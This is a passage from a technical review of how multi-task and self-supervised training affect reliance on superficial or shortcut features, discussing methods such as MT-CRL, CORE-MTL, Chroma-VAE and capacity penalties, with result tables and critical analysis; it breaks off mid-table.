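One feature can dominate this measure. Suppose one encoder outputs $(3s, v)$ and another outputs $(3s, w)$, where $s$ is the microphone, $v$ the voice and $w$ the words. If the three are independent and have equal variance, the CKA is $81/82$, or about 0.99. The encoders look almost identical, although the microphone is the only feature they share and their CKA would be 0 without it.

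### When one task's core feature misleads another

In the laboratory example, both heads predicted the same label. When tasks have different labels, the core feature of one can be superficial for another. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an encoder trained to recognise both cows and the type of scene. The encoder has to represent the animal for one head and the background for the other. If most cows in the training photographs are standing in pastures, the cow head can use the background too, and it will then make mistakes when cows appear by a river.

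They call whatever makes the two labels go together a label-label confounder, because the strength of the connection can change between data sets. Their Proposition 1 concerns two labels, $Y_a$ and $Y_b$, that are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and agree with probability $m$. Each label has its own core feature, a list of numbers $F_a$ or $F_b$ normally distributed around a mean that depends on that label. In training data with this structure, the log-odds that $Y_a$ is $+1$ are

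$$2\beta_a\cdot F_a + \ln\frac{m e^{b} + (1-m)e^{-b}}{m e^{-b} + (1-m)e^{b}}, \qquad b = \beta_b\cdot F_b.$$

The vectors $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ measure how clearly each feature indicates its own label. The first term is the evidence from $F_a$, and the second is that from $F_b$. If the labels are unrelated ($m=0.5$), the second term is zero. If the labels always agree, it is $2b$, and $F_b$ is as legitimate a clue to $Y_a$ as $F_a$ is. In between, the term levels off at $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$, because even knowing $Y_b$ exactly leaves $Y_a$ uncertain. If the labels agree 90% of the time, that limit is 2.20.

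The best classifier for the training data therefore uses the other task's feature whenever $m$ is not 0.5. According to the proposition, a classifier trained on limited data will also give $F_b$ some weight even when the labels are unrelated, because a finite sample always contains some chance correlation. The more tasks an encoder serves, the more irrelevant features each head can use to fit this noise.

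The formula does not depend on joint training, however. An encoder trained on $Y_a$ alone receives the same raw input, and using $F_b$ would lower its loss too. Joint training makes $F_b$ easier to use, because the encoder already has to compute it for the other head. Experiments would have to test whether this increases reliance on $F_b$ in practice.

Hu and colleagues tested this on two artificial data sets. In Multi-SEM, each of two labels has its own set of normally distributed features, and the probability that the labels agree changes between training and test. Multi-MNIST shows two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. The pairs in the test set never occur in training, so the left digit is a misleading clue to the right one.

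Reliance on a feature is measured by how strongly the output for the right label responds to small changes in that feature. The spurious score is the share of this response that comes from features belonging to the other task.

| | Multi-SEM, separate | Multi-SEM, joint | Multi-MNIST, separate | Multi-MNIST, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Accuracy after the shift | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
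| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

Joint training lowered accuracy after the shift by 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Difficulty in optimising two losses at once can't explain the drop, because joint training slightly raised training accuracy. The spurious score nearly doubled on Multi-SEM and rose by about a quarter on Multi-MNIST. Separate training also gave spurious scores well above zero, as expected if label correlation pushes any encoder towards spurious features and joint training only strengthens that effect.

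A gradient-based score can mislead when a classifier is very confident, as the microphone example showed. Using a share reduces this problem, because a flat probability curve shrinks the response to both tasks' features. The accuracy drop on Multi-MNIST is also fairly small compared with the variation between results (standard deviations of about 1.5 to 2 points for each digit).

The gap between joint and separate training grew with the number of tasks. With two tasks, accuracy was 0.846 for joint training and 0.874 for separate training. With eight, accuracy was 0.719 and 0.797, and the spurious scores were 0.594 and 0.435. Hu and colleagues label these as Multi-SEM results, but the two-task figures match those they report elsewhere for Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which data set the results come from. Separately trained networks also got worse as tasks were added, presumably because the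 inputs contained more irrelevant features.

These results show that joint training can increase reliance on superficial features, but the data sets were built to make this happen. In the same paper, joint training did better than separate training on three collections of real images whose training and test sets showed different buildings, cities or types of scene. A second task can supply a misleading clue, but it can also help the encoder learn something useful, and which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the data.

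### Giving each head its own features

If the encoder has to keep both the cow and the pasture, one remedy is to stop the cow head from using the pasture. Hu and colleagues do this with a method called MT-CRL, for multi-task causal representation learning. It replaces the single encoder with several smaller ones, called modules, usually eight. The head for task $t$ receives the weighted sum

$$\sum_i A_{t,i}\,\Phi_i(x),$$

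where $\Phi_i(x)$ is the output of module $i$ and $A_{t,i}$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. A weight of zero cuts the head off from that module.

One penalty discourages correlations between the modules' outputs, because separate modules would not help if they all contained the same mixture of features. Another pushes the weights in $A$ towards zero, so that each head uses few modules, and a third term keeps the overall use of the modules balanced. These terms give the heads distinct sources of information, but they don't identify which sources are superficial.

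MT-CRL compares two sets of data in which the labels are correlated differently. The gradient of a head's loss with respect to $A_{t,i}$ shows whether using module $i$ more would lower that loss. If the module encodes the background, using it more may lower the cow head's loss in one set and raise it in the other. MT-CRL penalises differences between these gradients, so training favours modules that are equally useful in both sets.

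The next table shows Hu and colleagues' results as percentage improvements over ordinary joint training. MovieLens contains film ratings, with a task for each genre, and the last three datasets are the collections of real images. The PCGrad method changes the tasks' gradients when they conflict.

| Method | Multi-MNIST | MovieLens | Taskonomy | CityScape | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | +3.3% | +0.2% | −2.5% | −2.4% | −12.2% |
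| PCGrad | +4.5% | +0.2% | +3.1% | +2.1% | +7.4% |
| MT-CRL without the comparison of gradients | +5.9% | +0.2% | +3.2% | +1.5% | +4.3% |
| MT-CRL | +8.1% | +1.1% | +7.1% | +2.8% | +8.2% |

MT-CRL did best on every data set, with an average improvement of 5.5%. Without the comparison of gradients, the average improvement was only 3.0%. But PCGrad, which does not try to identify superficial features, also improved results by 3.5% on average. Higher accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has made the heads less reliant on such features.

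Hu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the modules. On MovieLens, the ordinary network predicted ratings of children's films partly with a module that responded to title words such as "strip" and "die". They suggest this happened because some children's titles contain "club", which often appears with those words in the titles of crime and war films. With MT-CRL, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Parenthood" and "Jungle" instead. On Multi-MNIST, maps of the influential pixels showed that each head relied mainly on its own digit.

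The method needs data in which the misleading correlation changes. Hu and colleagues used the validation set for this, and gave the other methods the same labels as extra training data to make the comparison fair. If the training and validation data come from the same source, the background may be equally helpful in both, so nothing in the data would lead the method to reject it.

MT-CRL also leaves the unwanted feature in the encoder. The cow head may ignore the background module, but the module remains for the scene head. An engineer who discards the heads and trains a new classifier on all the modules, as PASE users do, loses the protection that the learned weights provided.

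#### Keeping nuisance information away from every head

*CORE-MTL* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation into what the tasks need and everything else. All the heads use the same "semantic" part, which should contain features such as the shapes and positions of objects. The "residual" part, which no head can access, should contain colour, lighting and other features of appearance.

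To push information into the right part, the method trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the semantic and residual parts together. In the version designed for physical scenes, the decoder calculates the shape of surfaces from the semantic part, and their colour and the lighting from the residual part. Another loss lowers the CKA between the two parts. The method also combines one image's semantic part with another's residual part, decodes the result into a new image, and trains the heads to give that new image the labels of the image that supplied the semantic part.

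This is useful against features that no task needs. It is less suited to the problem of the cow and the pasture. The scene head needs the background, so the background belongs in the semantic part, which is also the input to the cow head.

Wu and colleagues added a shortcut to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The tasks are to label every pixel by class, such as road or building, and to estimate distances. They gave each class its own fixed colour in the training images, then swapped the colours between classes in the test images. The table gives accuracy for the labelled pixels and the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. MTAN is an older method that lets each task select from the shared features.

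| Method | mIoU, original colours | mIoU, swapped colours | Pixel accuracy, original | Pixel accuracy, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.781 | 0.336 | 94.0% | 45.0% |
| MTAN | 0.790 | 0.360 | 94.2% | 42.0% |
| CORE-MTL | 0.830 | 0.374 | 94.9% | 48.9% |

CORE-MTL scored best with swapped colours, but all six methods that Wu and colleagues tested evidently still relied heavily on colour, since each lost more than half of its mIoU. CORE-MTL's mIoU fell the most, by 0.456, because it had started highest. Its pixel accuracy fell the least. The results give the method some support, but they are far from showing that it removed the shortcut.

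Results are also mixed when networks trained on computer-game images are tested on real streets. CORE-MTL reached an mIoU of 0.5435 on the real streets, hardly more than the 0.5407 of ordinary joint training. In a separate test of the CKA penalty, the score was highest, at 0.5795, without the penalty. Swapping the residual parts seemed more useful, raising the score from 0.5303 to 0.5657 at the best setting. None of these tests on changed data includes separately trained networks, so they cannot show whether joint training had increased the reliance on appearance.

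Wu and colleagues also give a proof that balancing the tasks' gradients cannot solve the problem while semantic and residual information remain mixed. In the proof, a head receives the single number $\cos\psi\,Z_s + \sin\psi\,Z_r$, where $Z_s$ is the semantic feature, $Z_r$ is the residual one, and $\psi$ sets how much they mix. If the variance of $Z_r$ later increases by $\Delta$, the head's squared error rises by $\beta^2\sin^2\psi\,\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the weight the head learned.

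The result depends on the head receiving only one number. If it also received $-\sin\psi\,Z_s + \cos\psi\,Z_r$, a linear head could combine the two numbers to recover $Z_s$ exactly. Mixing features does no harm in itself when a head has enough information to separate them. The proof also assumes that $Z_r$ is noise unrelated to the label, so it does not cover shortcuts, which predict the label in training.

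#### A separate part for a known superficial feature

When engineers know the superficial feature and have labels for it, they can train a model to predict it as a separate task. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compare several methods based on this idea. In their chest X-ray data set, the main task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the superficial feature is the patient's sex. They also use retinal scans and a set of handwritten digits in which the superficial feature is stroke thickness.

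In the methods closest to MT-CRL, the encoder divides its representation into $z_1$ and $z_2$. One linear head predicts the disease from $z_1$, and another predicts the superficial feature from $z_2$. The training loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(L_1 + L_2\big) + \lambda D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the heads' losses and $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Without $D$, nothing would stop $z_1$ from also encoding the patient's sex if that helped to predict the disease. With it, information about sex in $z_1$ raises the loss because $z_2$ contains it too.

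Of the three measures that Müller and Berens tested for $D$, distance correlation and mutual information are zero only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero whenever $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution. It would therefore be zero even if they were identical copies, and each contained all the information in the other.

The benchmark also includes an adversarial method and rebalancing. The adversarial method trains the encoder to make the superficial feature unpredictable from the whole representation. Rebalancing repeats examples of the rarer combinations of label and superficial feature. Müller and Berens found that the methods improved classification when the misleading correlation in training was strong. The best models combined rebalancing with a method that separates the features in the representation. They were more robust than models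 trained with rebalancing alone and required a similar amount of computation.

One likely reason is that the two goals in the loss conflict when the labels are correlated. If the disease and sex labels match in 90% of the training images, and each label is split evenly between its two values, perfect codes for them have a correlation of 0.8. The dependence penalty would then apply even if $z_1$ encoded only the disease and $z_2$ only the patient's sex. Balancing the data removes the correlation, so the encoder can predict both labels well while keeping $z_1$ and $z_2$ independent.

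Müller and Berens also found differences between the representations that did not show up in the classification scores. An engineer therefore still has to probe $z_1$ to find out whether it is free of the superficial feature. If it is free of that feature, the engineer can share $z_1$ alone with other users. Publishing $z_2$ as well would give them the superficial feature in a convenient form.

### Similar representations

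Another possible sign of consensus is that encoders trained on different sets of tasks end up with similar representations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with the positions of 5,075 real cities. The networks were given only numbered cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three, and never the coordinates. Each of the seven kinds of question served as a task.

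Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations, even when they had no task in common. The average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Park takes this as partial support for the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.

In this experiment, the networks could be expected to converge on something useful, because every answer depended on the cities' coordinates, making these a core feature for all seven tasks. But a shortcut shared by all the tasks would also make networks converge. In the laboratory example, if the microphone gives the right answer 95% of the time in every set and there is room for one feature, every encoder will keep the microphone. Their CKA will be 1, even though their representations are entirely superficial.

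Two networks' representations can also be similar because of the networks' design or because some features are easy to compute. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that Robinson and colleagues later used. Pairs of untrained networks had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with only 0.41 for pairs trained to recognise texture.

The core feature can be present even when similarity is low. Park could read the coordinates from most of the single-task networks with a linear probe, even though the networks arranged the cities differently. The probe tests only for the coordinates, while CKA compares whole representations.

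Even when joint training gives a network a representation that serves every task, the network can learn new data in a way that serves only the task that introduced it. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks, added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and fine-tuned it on questions about them from one task at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

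## Limiting capacity so that objectives must share features

In the example with two laboratories, joint training kept only the voice when the representation had room for a single feature. Real encoders have much more room, but an engineer can reduce it, for instance by penalizing the size of the representation. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) tests whether joint training with such a penalty makes a classifier rely less on superficial features. This is the closest test so far of the mechanism behind the consensus claim. The method worked very well on artificial data, but on real data most of the gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

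### Why reconstruction can favour the core feature

Kulkarni and colleagues start from a simple data model. Each example has a label $y$ and a superficial attribute $s$, both either −1 or +1. The input contains a noisy copy of each:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{sup}} \sim \mathcal{N}(s,\, \sigma_{\text{sup}}^2).$$

In 900 of the 1,000 training examples, $s$ equals $y$. The core feature has a variance of 0.6 and the superficial feature 0.1, so the superficial feature is less noisy. A linear classifier trained on such data tends to rely on it.

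The second objective is to reconstruct the input after adding noise to it. If the network reconstructs each feature separately, by multiplying its noisy value by a weight $w_i$, the best weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + 1}{\sigma_i^2 + 1 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The 1 is the square of the feature's mean, which is +1 or −1. With a noise variance of 1, the best weights are about 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the superficial one. The core feature gets more weight because it varies more, so the noise obscures a smaller share of its variation.

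This difference is too small to exclude the superficial feature unless the total weight is limited. Starting from zero, a small increase in $w_i$ lowers the expected squared error at a rate of $2(\sigma_i^2+1)$, which is 3.2 for the core feature and 2.2 for the superficial one. Suppose the two weights can add up to no more than 0.1. Even when the core feature has all of it, its rate is still about 2.7, which is above 2.2, so the error is lowest if the superficial feature gets nothing. If the limit is well above 1.14, the sum of the two best weights, both features can have their best weights.

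The argument depends on how large each feature's values are, not on which feature is core. If the superficial feature had means of ±2, its rate would be 8.2, and the same limit would leave only the superficial feature.

### The result on artificial data

To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a small linear network. Its shared layer multiplies the two features by $a_{\text{core}}$ and $a_{\text{sup}}$, and passes the results to one head that predicts the label and another that reconstructs the input. They fixed the layer's norm, $|a_{\text{core}}| + |a_{\text{sup}}|$, at either 0.1 or 10. They also restricted the size of the heads' weights, since large weights could undo the limit by scaling small outputs back up. In joint training, the reconstruction loss had ten times the weight of the classification loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

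| Training | Norm 0.1 | Norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 64.15% | 48.30% |
| Classification and reconstruction | 94.02% | 0.0% |

Adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy by almost 30 points under the tight limit but lowered it to zero under the loose one. The loose limit left the shared layer enough weight to reconstruct the core feature well while giving the superficial feature a larger weight, and the classification head relied on the feature with the larger weight.

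These are single figures with no measure of spread, and one of them is hard to explain. If the core feature's variance is 0.6, no linear classifier can be expected to exceed about 90% on the worst group, yet the table lists 94.02%. That figure would make sense if 0.6 were the standard deviation, and the argument about reconstruction would still hold.

### The result on real data

For real images and text, Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on a labelled task. The second objective was to fill in hidden parts of the same images or hidden words in the same texts, as in the networks' pre-training. The full loss is

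$$L_{\text{label}} + \alpha_{\text{aux}}\, L_{\text{aux}} + \alpha_{\text{reg}}\big(\lVert h_{\text{label}}\rVert_1 + \lVert h_{\text{aux}}\rVert_1\big),$$

where $h_{\text{label}}$ and $h_{\text{aux}}$ are the representations that the two heads receive. The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a representation, which they scaled by its size. The penalty pushes many of these values towards zero. It replaces the strict limit of the artificial experiment with a price, so the network can still use more room if that lowers the other losses enough.

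They tested each ingredient separately on Waterbirds and on a small version of CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The superficial feature in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs. "No labels" means they chose each model by its average accuracy on the validation set. "Labels" means they had group labels for the validation set and chose each model by its worst-group accuracy.

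| Training | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, labels | Comments, no labels | Comments, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 85.4 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 5.6 | 67.4 ± 2.1 |
| With penalty | 82.0 ± 5.4 | 86.4 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 4.0 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| With second objective | 80.1 ± 4.6 | 85.3 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 6.6 | 68.5 ± 0.4 |
| With both | 83.3 ± 3.4 | 87.5 ± 2.7 | 53.7 ± 4.3 | 69.4 ± 1.7 |

The combination beat plain training in all four columns, by 2.0 to 3.2 points, and average accuracy also rose slightly. But the separate effects of the second objective and the penalty were inconsistent. On Waterbirds without group labels, the second objective alone changed nothing, and the penalty alone gave more than half of the combined gain. (The entries for plain training and the second objective alone have the same standard deviations too, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) On the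 comments without group labels, the second objective alone did best, and adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

With spreads of 3 to 7 points and only five runs, none of these differences is reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 3.2 points on Waterbirds without group labels is about −3 to +9. For the gain of 6.7 points from the second objective alone on the comments, it is about −2 to +16. The combination gave a gain in all four comparisons, which is mildly encouraging, but they come from only two data sets. If runs vary by 4 points, an experiment would need about 28 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points.

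Using group labels to choose the model made a larger difference than the method did. It raised the plain network's worst-group accuracy by 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 15.8 points on the comments. An engineer who can label the groups in a small validation set should probably do that first.

#### Comparison with methods that use group labels

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) uses group labels throughout training to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. The next table compares both with the combined method on the full CivilComments set, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the superficial feature is the presence of words such as "never". All the methods had group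 labels for the validation set, but only group DRO had them for the training set.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 85.4 ± 1.4 |
| JTT | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 85.9 ± 2.5 |
| Second objective and penalty | 68.2 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 87.5 ± 2.7 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 93.9 ± 0.7 |

On MultiNLI and Waterbirds, the combined method closed only a fifth to a quarter of the gap between plain training and group DRO. The 6.9-point gain on CivilComments is much larger than the spread, but some of it may come from differences in training, because Kulkarni and colleagues took the plain, JTT and group DRO figures for both text sets from another paper. Their own plain network reached 67.4% on the small comments set with far less training data, although that set also has a smaller test sample.

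Comparing figures from different papers is an unreliable way to judge gains of this size. For group DRO on Waterbirds, *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, four points below the figure in the table, and *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 86.7%.

#### Training from scratch

Without pre-training, the combined method failed. On Waterbirds without group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 4.5% for plain training. With group labels for validation, it reached 12.0%, while JTT reached 49.9%. On the comments, it was within about 2 points of plain training and again scored below JTT.

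Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn to fill in hidden parts of images from fewer than 5,000 of them. A task that the network performs badly doesn't constrain its features much. PASE's heads can learn their tasks from the available speech, so the failure might not recur there, but nobody has shown that the method works on an encoder that, like PASE, starts from random weights. Kulkarni and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not probe the representations, so it is unknown whether the background was any harder to read from them.

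### When limited capacity favours the shortcut

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about capacity. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, after adding a small blue square to 90% of the blond examples. The networks had a narrow hidden layer of 4, 32 or 128 units. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the answer showed that networks with fewer units in this layer relied more on the square, while those with more units also used other parts of the image.

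Yang and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct the photographs from a classifier's hidden layer. It reproduced the square sharply but the faces badly, and the reconstructed faces that came with a square all looked much the same. They conclude that networks encode a shortcut first when it predicts the label and takes little information to describe. The heat maps are weak evidence because they show only one photograph and are presented without accuracies for the three widths, but further experiments support the general point.

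In one of these, they trained a classifier jointly with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it, with a penalty on the information in the list. Like Kulkarni and colleagues' method, this combines a classification objective, a reconstruction objective and a limit on the representation they share. Adding the autoencoder did not help. On coloured digits whose colours usually pointed to the wrong answer at test time, accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 17.8% for the classifier alone. When they moved the blue square to the people without blond hair, both networks scored below 5%.

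Their solution, Chroma-VAE, uses the narrow layer to capture the shortcut. It splits the representation into a small part $z_1$ and a larger part $z_2$. The decoder reconstructs the image from both, but the classifier receives only $z_1$, so the shortcut tends to end up there. The engineer then discards that classifier and trains a new one on $z_2$. On the coloured digits, the new classifier was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 75% for the best possible rule based on the digit's shape. If $z_1$ was too large, it encoded the digit as well as the colour. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, probably because the autoencoder modelled the X-rays poorly.

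#### Reconciling the two findings

Whether a limit removes a shortcut depends on how much capacity each feature uses and how much it lowers each loss. We can illustrate this with invented figures for the blue square and the hair, assuming that their reductions in loss add together.

| Feature | Room needed | Fall in classification loss | Fall in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square (superficial) | 1 unit | 0.40 | 0.01 |
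| Hair (core) | 5 units | 0.30 | 0.20 |

An encoder with a capacity of less than 5 units can fit only the square, however much weight the reconstruction loss has. With 6 or more units, it can fit both the square and the hair. Between 5 and 6 units, it can keep only one, and it keeps the hair if the weight on reconstruction is above about 0.5. In general, the useful range of capacities is only as wide as the capacity the shortcut takes up, so if the shortcut is very compact, an engineer would have to set the capacity almost exactly.

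A capacity penalty makes this harder. It adds a fixed amount to the loss for each unit of capacity used, so the model keeps a feature only if it lowers the weighted losses by more than the penalty it adds. With a weight of 1 on reconstruction, the model drops the hair, which is the core feature, when the penalty reaches 0.10 per unit, but keeps the square until the penalty reaches 0.41. The model would drop the square first only if reconstruction had a weight above 11.

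Kulkarni and colleagues' artificial data suited the method. Each feature was a single number, so neither took less information to encode, and reconstruction, which had a weight of 10, favoured the core feature. The blue square does not meet these conditions because it takes so little information to encode. Yang and colleagues point out that the water or land backgrounds in Waterbirds take a relatively large amount of information to describe, so a limit on capacity should work better against them than against the square.

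But the background also fills much of each picture, so a network needs to represent it to fill in hidden parts. This may be why the second objective alone did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds. Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced the second objective with SimCLR's matching objective, which involves no reconstruction, and worst-group accuracy was about the same (84.0% without group labels). The gain on Waterbirds therefore probably did not come from the preference for high-variance features that worked on the artificial data.

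In speech, the recording channel is likely to resemble the blue square. It is constant within a recording, so it takes little capacity to encode, and several of PASE's heads can use it. A tight limit on capacity would probably remove detail about the speech before it removed the channel. The limit would also hurt a general-purpose encoder, since PASE+ became more accurate with a wider representation.

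### Related results from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have directly replicated Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments. In the nearest later work, Wen and colleagues penalised the representation while training on one objective. Their penalty combined the squared size of the representation with its nuclear norm, which falls when the representation uses fewer independent directions.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.0% with plain training to 79.8% with the penalty, while average accuracy fell from 97.1% to 89.5%. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the last layer's weights instead, gave nearly the same result (78.9% and 89.7%). The figures for plain training came from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of both changes. The penalty was more clearly useful for recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, where worst-group accuracy was 52.6% with it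 and 44.8% with weight decay.

In a simulation by Wen and colleagues where the core and superficial features were known, an L1 penalty set 68% of the superficial features' weights to zero, but also 49% of the core features' weights. Adding a squared penalty lowered these shares to 56% and 35%, and gave the smallest error on data from a new source. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, which is harmful if the dropped features still predict well on data from other sources.

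*Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (2026) comes closer to the joint set-up in a simulation that penalises the first layer that all the tasks share. The method generally predicts better and selects relevant inputs better than training on each task alone. The simulated tasks do depend on the same few inputs, and the reported results include no shortcut.

Other recent work is closer to Yang and colleagues' view. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) trains a network with no hidden layer to find shortcuts, assuming that such a network can use shortcuts because they are simple, but can't use the real causes. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies models that score answers about images, and links their use of text-only shortcuts to limited capacity. Its experiment varied the number of patches the model divides an image into. The number of patches was related to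 performance on new data, but increasing it eventually stopped helping.

Compact networks do not always rely more on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with larger learning rates made networks both less reliant on superficial features and easier to compress. This compressibility came from the training, without a capacity limit that forced features to compete.

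### Choosing the settings

An engineer trying the method should start with an encoder that can already perform the second objective reasonably well. Training a very small classifier first is also worthwhile. If it does almost as well as a large one on the training data but fails on the conflicting cases, the shortcut is compact, and limiting capacity is unlikely to help.

The next step is to train the four versions that Kulkarni and colleagues compared (plain, penalty only, second objective only, and both) with the same search over learning rates. The learning rate can matter more than the penalty. In plain training, its rank correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.57 on Waterbirds and −0.80 on the comments, so a method could do better just because its search was wider.

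Kulkarni and colleagues tried penalty weights of about 0.37, 1 and 2.7, after scaling the L1 norm by the size of the representation. In their analysis, lower penalty weights went with better worst-group accuracy on the comments (rank correlation −0.30) but worse on Waterbirds (+0.41), although they write that lower values gave better accuracy. The engineer therefore has to try both higher and lower values, and should include zero. As in the artificial experiment, the heads' weights also need a limit, such as weight decay or a fixed norm.

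They tried the same three values for the weight of the second objective, and the choice among them made little difference, with rank correlations below 0.1. The artificial experiment used a weight of 10, so a wider search is reasonable. The weight is too high once accuracy on the labelled task drops in every group.

Worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set is the best basis for choosing among these settings. When there are no group labels, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy on the worst class instead. This can work when the mistakes fall mostly on one class. But in the example with 1,000 recordings, if the conflicting cases are split evenly between angry and calm, the microphone rule scores 95% on both classes and the voice rule scores 90%, so this criterion would select the shortcut.

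Probing the frozen representation for both features gives a clearer indication of whether the capacity limit is too tight or too loose. Accuracy alone can't show this.

| Core feature readable | Superficial feature readable | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tighten the limit, or keep both and retrain the last layer on balanced data |
| Yes | No | Keep the setting and check it with more runs |
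| No | Yes | Loosen the limit, or find a second objective that depends more on the core feature |
| No | No | Loosen the limit |

Yang and colleagues' coloured digits illustrate the last row. When they made the penalty on information in Chroma-VAE 100 times as strong, accuracy fell to about 50% on both ordinary test images and those with misleading colours. The gap between the two test sets disappeared only because the classifier was guessing.

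## Choosing objectives that do not share a shortcut

A limit on capacity is hard to set well, and no limit removes a shortcut that lowers the loss of every objective. An engineer has more control over the objectives and can try to choose them so that no superficial feature helps with all of them. Experiments on images show that varied objectives make an encoder more useful, but also suggest that the objectives may hardly constrain each other if the encoder can detect from the input which objective applies. A theory of conditional independence explains which objectives suit a given task, and researchers have used it to choose and weight speech objectives before training.

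### A table of features and objectives

A practical first step is to list the suspected superficial features and check, for each objective, whether a head given only one of those features could lower its loss. The table does this for three vision objectives. In relative position, the network predicts which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied next to another. In colourisation, it predicts the colours of a grey photograph. In matching, it recognises two altered copies of the same patch. The entries are inferred from how the tasks work, not measured.

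| Feature | Relative position | Colourisation | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour fringes from the lens | Yes, they show where a patch was | No, the input is grey | Partly, both copies have them |
| Logo in a fixed corner | Yes, it gives away the corner | Only for the logo's own colours | Yes, if few other photographs have it |
| Noise pattern of the camera | No, it is the same all over the photograph | Slightly, if each camera adds a tint | Yes, both copies have it |
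| Background, such as grass or sky | Yes, sky is usually above grass | Yes, grass is usually green | Yes, both copies show it |

The background is superficial if the encoder is meant for recognising animals, but it helps with all three objectives. Combining them will therefore not exclude the background from the representation, whatever the encoder's capacity. The engineer would have to change the photographs or add an objective that the background doesn't help with.

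The other features help with some objectives more than others, but an encoder with spare capacity will probably still keep them. Training stops rewarding a feature only when it helps with none of the objectives. Engineers can sometimes make a feature useless to all of them by changing the inputs. For example, using grey images for every objective would hide most of the colour fringes.

Measurements can replace the guesses for features that have labels. In the relative position task, a head that assigns equal probability to the eight positions has a loss of $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. If a head given only the logo's location has a lower loss, the entry is "yes", and the size of the drop shows how strongly the objective rewards the feature. The lens that Minderer and colleagues developed can help with features that nobody has thought of, because it shows which parts of an image each objective depends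 on.

### Four objectives on one network

In *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, Doersch and Zisserman (2017) trained one encoder on these three objectives and a fourth, motion segmentation, in which the network predicts from a single video frame which pixels will move. The encoder was most of a ResNet-101, a very deep image network, and had 88 convolutional layers and about 30 million weights. Each objective had its own head.

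They tested the encoders in three ways. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses. They also fine-tuned the encoder to find objects in photographs (PASCAL VOC, scored by mean average precision) and to estimate distances in indoor scenes (NYU, scored by the share of pixels where the estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance). The last row is for an encoder trained on ImageNet's human labels.

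| Training | ImageNet, frozen | Object detection | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
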